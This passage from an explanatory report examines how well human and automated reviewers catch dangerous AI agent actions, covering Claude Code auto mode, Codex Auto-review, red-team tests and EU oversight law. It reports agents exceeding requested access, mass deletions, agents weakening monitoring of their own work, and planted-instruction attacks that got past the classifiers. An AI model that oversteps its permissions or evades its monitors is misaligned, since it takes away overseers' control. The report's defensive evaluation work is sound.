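and a range of that width on either side of *p* will include the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. For Anthropic's experiment, *p* is 0.136 and *n* is 1,053, so the margin is about 2 percentage points. With 60 planted requests and the same catch rate, it is about 9 points. A firm whose reviewers refused 8 out of 60 would know that they miss most dangerous requests, but not whether they catch 5 per cent or 20.

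Small samples are even less useful for detecting fatigue. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17 to 5 per cent, a deployer needs about 100 planted requests early in sessions and another 100 late in them. It could then begin to estimate its own fatigue curve instead of assuming one, as Turan's simulation had to.

When reviewers catch everything, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 20 catches in a row don't prove that a reviewer never misses. It is better to calculate how likely a perfect score would be if the reviewers did miss some. If they miss a share *m* of dangerous requests, the chance of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1 per cent and 300 trials, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So 300 trials without a miss are reasonable evidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. With one miss, equally strong evidence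 requires about 475 trials.

| Planted requests | Margin of error at a 13.6% catch rate | Miss rate that a perfect score supports |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9 points | Below 5% |
| 100 | 7 points | Below 3% |
| 300 | 4 points | Below 1% |
| 1,053 | 2 points | Below 0.3% |

Ten reviewers who each handle 20 requests a day see 200 in total. If one request in 100 is planted, they see two planted requests a day, so collecting 300 would take 150 working days, or about seven months. A smaller firm may never collect enough to support a claim that its reviewers catch 99 per cent. It can still find out within a few weeks whether they catch most planted requests or hardly any, which is usually more urgent to know.

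These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but repeated trials on the same people are not. Anthropic tested each person once. A firm that runs 300 trials on three reviewers learns a lot about those three but little about whoever replaces them. An average can also hide a weak reviewer. If two reviewers catch every harmful action and a third catches none, the team's rate is 67 per cent, but every harmful action sent to the third goes through. The firm should look at the results separately for each reviewer and each kind of danger, since a reviewer who catches every harmful deletion may still miss harmful payments.

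The catch rate then shows how much protection approval gives for a particular action. The agent that makes 400 calls a day requests one permanent deletion a day. If one in 100 of those requests is a mistake, it makes between three and four mistaken requests a year. Reviewers would let through about three of these a year at a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, or roughly one every three years at 90 per cent.

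## Adding an automated reviewer to the human one

An automated reviewer is a second AI model or classifier that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. It doesn't get tired, but it makes mistakes of its own, so a deployer needs to know how many it makes and whether a person would catch them. Anthropic offers one called auto mode in its coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI offers one called Auto-review in its coding agent, Codex.

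### How auto mode decides on an action

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code takes each action through a fixed sequence and stops at the first step that applies:

1. The program checks the permission rules that the user and the organisation have set. A rule can allow an action, refuse it or send it to the user.
2. If no rule applies, the program allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, with a few exceptions such as protected files.
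3. Everything else goes to the classifier, a separate Claude model. This includes most shell commands and requests to websites.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed.

Auto mode suspends any permission broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as permission to run any Python program. Otherwise the commands that can do the most damage would never reach the classifier.

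The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. By default it blocks dozens of actions, including releases to production, mass deletions in cloud storage and changes to who can access a system. It also compares the action with the user's request. In one case at Anthropic, auto mode caught an agent trying to get a role with full administrative control when the user had asked for read-only access to billing data.

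A user can lift many blocks by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, to allow overwriting the history of a shared code branch, the user has to name the branch. But the classifier should never approve certain categories of action, such as sending code or secrets to an outsider, and an organisation can add its own categories. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

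The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the contents so that an attacker's text can't reach it. A separate probe scans the contents for planted instructions. But removing this information also means that if the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

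The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. In Anthropic's early tests, the quick stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of dangerous actions it missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 dangerous actions in real sessions, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model.

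In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a code change without saying that the agent could overwrite the shared history.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. The limit matters because each new attempt is another chance to get past the classifier. If each attempt had an independent 11 per cent chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be about 30 per cent in three attempts and 90 per cent in twenty. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true chances are probably lower.

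When an agent runs without a user, there is nobody to ask about a blocked action. The action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working no matter how many of its actions have been blocked. A deployer that leaves agents running overnight should therefore add its own circuit breaker that halts an agent after repeated blocks.

### How Codex Auto-review differs

Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Auto-review applies only when Codex asks to do something outside those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped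 to ask the user after the other 3. With manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

The table compares the two designs, using the technical guide OpenAI's *Auto-review* for Codex.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the reviewer | Reads, most edits in the project folder, and actions that a permission rule settles | Anything the sandbox and its rules already allow |
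| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user, after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops work on the current request, after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| How a user overrides a block | By naming the action and its dangerous detail, except in some categories | By approving one retry of the exact action, which the reviewer can still deny |

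The Codex reviewer has more context and can look up missing facts, so it could check where "abc123" came from. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written, and OpenAI's testers sometimes misled it into approving commands. Anthropic reports that its own classifier did worse on dangerous actions when it saw the agent's messages and tool results, but that doesn't show which design is better for a different model.

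In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, Auto-review caught 90.3 per cent of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It also caught 99.3 per cent of attacks that used planted instructions to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. That second figure falls to 90.2 per cent when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses not very serious.

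Both products let some actions run without review. A harmful action inside the Codex sandbox never reaches the reviewer, and neither do most edits inside a Claude Code project. Those unreviewed edits caused many of the misses in *Measuring the Permission Gate*.

### Which products use automated review by default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would follow a week later.

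By 12 November, auto mode was the default on every plan for Claude Code sessions with a user present, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Manual approval is still the default for scripts that run Claude Code without a user, and for organisations that use its settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. In a script, an action that needs approval fails unless the developer has set up something to approve it.

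OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 but has not made it the default. The Chinese edition of its permissions guide, *权限*, recommends starting with the mode that asks the user. In the desktop app, users have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it.

A firm that updated Claude Code in the autumn may have switched from human to automated approval without anyone there deciding to. Anthropic promised to notify Enterprise administrators first, but a firm should still check which mode its staff's sessions start in.

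### The evidence for auto mode

Anthropic ran, commissioned or took part in all four of the following tests.

In an experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted commands (89 per cent) and did equally well early and late in sessions.

In Anthropic's review of flagged sessions from May and June 2026, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions, compared with 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic examined.

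This comparison uses real work, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different tasks. The percentages also don't account for how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto mode sessions. Flagged sessions with serious harm would then make up 0.063 per cent of all manual sessions and 0.072 per cent of all auto mode sessions, which would reverse the result.

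The third test compared auto mode with an earlier version. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot for developing Apollo's methods. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was working in, such as whether a code repository was public. Auto mode's miss rate then fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

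That figure includes attacks that Anthropic had seen before making the changes. On new attacks, auto mode after the changes caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on these attacks had also started at 12 per cent, it would have fallen to roughly 8 per cent, so the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Nobody gave the same attacks to human approvers, so this test can't show whether auto mode is better than a person.

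The fourth test compared auto mode with Codex. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test July 2026 versions of both products against 72 attacks that used planted instructions. Trajectory Labs tried each attack ten times. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| | Without a reviewer | With the automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with three recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
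| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude Code clearly did better than Codex, but mostly because of its models rather than its reviewer. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on Codex by more than two-thirds. The test therefore mainly measures how well the models resist planted instructions and provides very little evidence about which reviewer is better.

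Even the result of zero successful attacks is less certain than it looks, because the ten attempts at each attack were not independent. If only the 72 different attacks count, zero successes supports a success rate below about 4 per cent, rather than the 0.4 per cent that 720 independent trials would support. Trajectory Labs also tested without the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

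### Two reviewers in series

With two reviewers in series, an action runs only if both allow it. In the experiment with planted commands, testers and auto mode judged the same commands, so the results show what a person would add to auto mode. Testers refused 6 commands that auto mode allowed, and auto mode blocked 800 that testers approved.

| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
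| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, auto mode and the human reviewer would have stopped 943 commands (937 + 6), or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for auto mode alone. To gain that extra 0.6 percentage points, a person would have to review everything that auto mode allowed, nearly all of it harmless.

If auto mode and the testers made their mistakes independently, the share of commands getting past both would be the product of their miss rates, 0.110 × 0.864 = 0.095, and together they would stop 90.5 per cent. For that to happen, the testers would have to refuse about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They refused only 6, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The likely reason is that some commands looked harmless to both.

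Auto mode doesn't normally put the two in series, though. The user mostly comes in after a block and can overrule it. If the testers had made the final decision on all 937 blocked commands, and had decided as they did in the experiment, only 137 would have stayed blocked. The catch rate would have fallen to 13 per cent, slightly below the testers' rate alone. Users probably take more care over a blocked action than over a routine prompt, but a deployer should measure how often they overrule the classifier. The risk that users will overrule correct blocks is also a good reason to have categories of action that no user can approve from within auto mode.

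### Adding a cap of 20 deletions

The 110 commands that got past both reviewers are 10.4 per cent of the total. A speed limit can't reduce that share, but it can limit the resulting damage.

A fault in the cleanup agent at Anthropic caused it to delete about 200 workloads. The deletions were all alike, so a reviewer that allowed the first would probably have allowed the rest. If a whole run like this got past both the human and the automated reviewer as often as a planted command did, it would delete all 200 workloads 10.4 per cent of the time. A limiter that halts the agent after 20 deletions, until a person restarts it, would reduce the loss to 20 workloads.

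| Controls | Chance that the fault gets through | Deletions if it does | Average deletions per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 86.4% | 200 | 173 |
| Auto mode | 11.0% | 200 | 22 |
| Both | 10.4% | 200 | 21 |
| Cap of 20 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| Both, with a cap of 20 | 10.4% | 20 | 2 |

On average, the cap alone does as well as the two reviewers together, and its worst case is ten times better. It also doesn't depend on anyone judging the agent's request correctly. Combining the cap with auto mode gives nearly all the benefit of the last row without a human reviewer. But the cap would not stop a single catastrophic request like the one at PocketOS.

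### The 11 per cent that still passes

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands got past it, and he would like more independent confirmation that it resists planted instructions. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that can cause harm.

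One reply is that manual approval let through 86 per cent of the same commands. This is a strong argument if the agent does the same amount of work either way, but an agent that no longer waits for approval usually does more. If it attempted eight times as many dangerous actions, about as many would get through as with manual approval.

Averages also mean less when someone is attacking the system, because an attacker can look for requests that pass and keep using them. Later in August, Willison (2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack that got past auto mode in most attempts. In a few runs, Claude detected the attack and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the command. People therefore need a way to halt an agent without going through the reviewer.

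Where attackers are the main concern, Willison seems right to prefer limiting what agents can access. If an agent can't read customer records, nobody can trick it into sending them to an outsider. Automated review is more convincing as a defence against an agent's own mistakes, which don't adapt to get past it.

### Shared blind spots

In each product, the agent and its reviewer come from the same company. Vaughan (2026), who writes about using Codex, calls this a "single-reviewer problem". The reviewer in Codex is a Codex agent. Claude Code's classifier is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and if that model is unavailable, the model doing the work may also review it.

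Trębacz and colleagues argue that separating the roles still helps. The agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat the need for approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Separation addresses this conflict of interest, but both models may still lack the same information. For example, both may classify deleting a certain volume as safe if neither has the information that this also deletes its backups.

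The planted commands can't show how serious this problem is, because people, not the agent, chose them. The 52 real actions are more relevant because a Claude model had tried to take each one. The classifier missed 17 per cent of those and 11 per cent of the planted commands. Shared blind spots would produce this difference, but the sample is too small to rule out chance, and Anthropic used a different version of the classifier.

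Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work. A deployer should therefore keep the reviewer's settings and logs where the agent can't change them.

A reviewer from another company may make different mistakes, though it may have learned from much of the same data. Fixed rules are a safer addition because they don't depend on any model's judgement. A deployer can compare possible second reviewers by giving each of them the same planted requests as the first reviewer and counting how many of the first reviewer's misses each one also misses.

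### The loss of a responsible person

If a classifier approves a payment instead of a person, the firm may be unable to name anyone who decided to make it. This is a serious objection to automated approval, although a person who clicks through hundreds of prompts is only nominally responsible.

A firm can instead make someone responsible for the result, as the team that develops Claude Code does. Claude writes about 90 per cent of that product's code, but the team's rule is "You land it, you own it", meaning that whoever adds a change to the shared code is responsible for it. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, explains that a classifier rates the risk of each proposed change and determines whether it needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

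From June to September 2026, the number of changes the team added more than doubled, while the share it had to reverse fell by more than 40 per cent. This suggests that less human review did not make the average change worse. The total number of reversals may still have risen, since twice as many changes with a 40 per cent lower reversal rate would mean a fifth more reversals. These figures also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

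Giving an agent a human owner is less useful if the owner doesn't understand the agent's work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the product's code. Someone without such a model can accept the blame for a fault without being able to find it. The owner should therefore be able to read the agent's log, change its rules and stop it, and should regularly check a sample of the actions the classifier allowed.

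### What a person should still review

Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its testers refused few dangerous commands, but they saw one dangerous command in a long series of prompts. Someone who reviews one production change a day can take ten minutes over it and check the facts independently. If that person caught 60 per cent of the dangerous changes that auto mode allowed, the share getting through would fall from 11 to 4.4 per cent.

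Claude Code's permission rules can make sure these changes reach a person. An "ask" rule brings up a prompt even in auto mode, and a "deny" rule blocks the action in every mode. Anthropic advises organisations to use deny rules in centrally managed settings for anything that must never run, because a developer's exception can override some of the classifier's rules. Telling the agent "don't deploy until I've checked" is weaker still, because although the classifier respects the instruction, the instruction can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation.

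For the agent that makes 400 calls a day, the classifier could review the 19 reversible changes, with a speed limit in case it misses a fault, while a person decides on the permanent deletion. That deletion should still need its second key, because ask and deny rules match only the literal text of a command and can miss the same deletion written differently.

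## What the law requires of human oversight and explanation

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk, and other rules require a person's involvement in decisions about credit, medical care or the use of weapons. Some of these rules require only that a person could have stepped in, while others require a person to make the decision, but none sets a minimum share of errors that the person must catch.

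### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The Act treats a system as high-risk if it has a listed use, or if it is a certain type of regulated product or a safety component of one. The listed areas include employment, education, critical infrastructure, essential services and law enforcement, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. An agent that ranks job applicants has a listed use, but one that tidies a company's test servers normally does not.

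Under draft guidance quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a provider (the Act's term for the company that develops and markets a system) can't call a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but two of their points matter to anyone who deploys a general-purpose agent. If a provider markets a system for every kind of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will generally assume that the provider intends those uses too. A deployer that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose can also take on the provider's duties, so a firm that sets a general office agent to rank job applicants may have to meet the Act's design requirements itself.

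Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products, partly because technical standards were late. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one such standard had come out. It covers quality management, so no company can yet claim the presumption for human oversight.

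Systems on the market before the relevant date stay exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool sold in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The American market access rule makes brokers block bad orders automatically, whereas the AI Act relies on people. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

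1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Nothing here requires a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop can be enough. But the system must stop in a "safe state". A stop button would not meet this requirement if it halted an agent halfway through moving a database and left the database unusable.

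The duty on automation bias is the oddest of the five, because people can be aware of a bias and still be misled by it. The clinicians who read knee scans knew they should not rely completely on the AI, but its wrong answers still misled them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act places this duty on providers, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people work. They add that the duty would be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer was biased usually requires knowing the right answer, which nobody knows for many decisions. They want future standards to refer to current research on automation bias.

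Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each would wrongly confirm 20 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, only 4 per cent would get past both. The true figure is probably higher, because both people look at the same two photographs. EU or national law can lift this requirement where lawmakers consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, the settings in which a false match can do the most damage.

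### What deployers must do

*Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The July amendment softened a more general duty to train staff about AI, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that these requirements for overseers remain.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. People have a right to know when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them.

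Deployers must normally keep the system logs they control for at least six months. If they delete logs after six months, an annual auditor will find only half the year's records, so it makes sense to keep them longer where data protection law allows.

The provider's instructions are the deployer's main source of information. Under *Article 13*, they must state how accurate the system was in testing, what could make it less accurate, which oversight measures it needs and how to interpret its output. The list does not include how often overseers catch the system's errors, so a provider can report 95 per cent accuracy even if nobody has measured this.

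### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to many of the same systems. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

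The word "solely" gives companies a reason to involve a person who does very little. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited one way of doing this. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective remedy, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

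The same reasoning can apply to a firm whose staff approve nearly everything an AI recommends. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of several drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal judges found that the human involvement was largely symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or what they were qualified to judge.

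In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR so that a contract could justify an automated decision even where a person could have made it. A deployer relying on the contract exception should check whether the proposal has become law.

Britain changed its own version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the relevant provisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also permits most automated decisions that do not use sensitive data such as health records, provided that people can find out about them, respond, get a human to intervene and contest them. British firms seem likely to use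 fewer token reviewers as a result, since they can admit that a decision is automated and concentrate on handling complaints.

### What people can ask to have explained

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act still applies when a human takes a real part in making the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a listed high-risk system, except systems for critical infrastructure, if the decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision.

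The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that it may therefore add little to the equivalent right in the GDPR. The GDPR right is fairly demanding. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in favour of an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn which of her data had been used and how, in terms she could understand, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

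It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amendment's new dates cover the chapter with Articles 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply to it. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, so an earlier claim would probably lead to a dispute about whether the right exists.

BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation, says an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. To meet that standard, a deployer should give the facts the system used and say what the human reviewer did with the result. Asking the model why it rejected an applicant and forwarding its answer is not enough, because the answer may not match the actual cause of the rejection.

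### Medical claims and 1.2 seconds

California's rule for health insurers is more specific about what the reviewer must do. Since January 2025, Senate Bill 1120 has barred AI and other software tools from denying, delaying or changing care based on medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so. That person must first consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances, and an inspector can check whether they opened those records.

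In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system at the insurer Cigna that compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. Doctors then signed off on denying the mismatched claims in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work, compared with 5,000 hours if they had spent one minute on each claim.

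Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system was simple code-matching software that sped up payment for routine procedures and approved most claims automatically. Cigna added that the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

These are fair points about the harm, since an unexpected bill is usually less serious than a missed treatment, but they do not show that a doctor reviewed the claims. If matching the codes is enough to decide a claim, a doctor has nothing to judge and the company could openly call the denials automated. If it isn't enough, 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to judge the claim. California's rule applies to any software tool and to reviews after treatment, so whether it covers such a system would depend on whether the denials were based on medical necessity, not on how Cigna describes the software.

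### Human judgement over weapons

The American military uses a looser standard. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgement in advance instead of approving each shot, for example by deciding where and for how long a missile defence system may fire by itself. The directive also requires realistic testing, senior review of many autonomous weapons, and controls that trained operators can readily understand and switch off.

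Statements between governments are vaguer still. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, and that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

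The Chinese wording is broader than Bessent's, but neither creates a duty that anyone could check. "Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers even an officer who switches a weapon on and leaves.

### Who takes the blame

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan School of Information, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and so avoid having to justify using it. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public could then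 review the agency's case.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over it. This can protect the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 fits this description fairly well. An Uber test car, driving itself, hit her as she crossed a road while the safety driver was looking at a phone. American crash investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent it. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, but Uber had given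 her a monotonous watching task, and researchers have known since the 1940s that people do such tasks badly.

Companies can also arrange this in advance. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) explains that American defendants have long cited a user's error to reduce what they owe, and that putting a person in the loop gives them more chances to do so. Some contracts make customers responsible for supervising systems they can't understand. The paper proposes moving liability to the people who design, test and govern the system. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, takes a step in that direction. It will help injured people obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a product was defective.

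Defenders of oversight rules can reasonably reply to Green that even a reviewer who catches few errors makes someone responsible for the decision. An applicant who is refused a loan or a job has someone to ask about it, and the organisation can't blame the computer. An appeal is also easier to judge well than a prompt that follows hundreds of others the same day, because the reviewer starts with a specific complaint and often with new evidence.

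But that benefit depends on people appealing. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal against denials from its system. At that rate, if 1,000 denials were wrong and every appeal succeeded, 950 would still stand. An appeal also can't help someone a weapon has already killed. The reply therefore justifies naming a responsible person, but not counting that person's approval as protection against errors.

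When an organisation names an overseer, a manager who can change or withdraw the system is a better choice than the clerk who clicks "approve". Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

### What an auditor should ask for

Auditors can easily check whether a firm has appointed and trained an overseer, but it is much harder to establish whether that person could stop a harmful decision. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm and so has an interest in the subject, makes this point about Article 14 in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) likewise finds that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with the requirement for effective oversight.

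An auditor can start by asking what the deployer expects its overseers to achieve. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to get better results than either the person or the system would alone. Each goal is more demanding than the one before and needs different evidence. The deployer should also state what catch rate it considers acceptable, and why, before anyone measures the actual rate.

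| Duty | Evidence to ask for | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers understand the system's limits | Their results on examples of the failures described in the instructions | Training certificates |
| They guard against automation bias | Catch and false alarm rates on planted errors, for each overseer | A warning on the screen |
| They can override the system | Recent refusals, with proof that the action did not happen anyway | A job description |
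| They can stop it safely | The time taken in an unannounced drill, and the state of the system afterwards | A stop button that nobody has tested |
| They have enough time | The spread of review times, beside the time needed to read a case | The number of reviewers |
| The deployer keeps logs | A five-month-old decision, reconstructed from the logs | A retention policy |
| Affected people get an explanation | Real letters, from which an outsider can tell what to contest | A general description of the model |

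Auditors should interpret override rates carefully, because a rate close to zero may mean either that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking its output.

Suppose a firm rejects 1,000 applications, 50 people appeal and 40 of them win. This 80 per cent success rate suggests that many of the other 950 rejections were wrong too, though the firm may present it as proof that its appeals process works. The share of wrong rejections is probably lower among the 950, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. To estimate it, the auditor can have a qualified person decide a random sample of the 950 again, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the original result.
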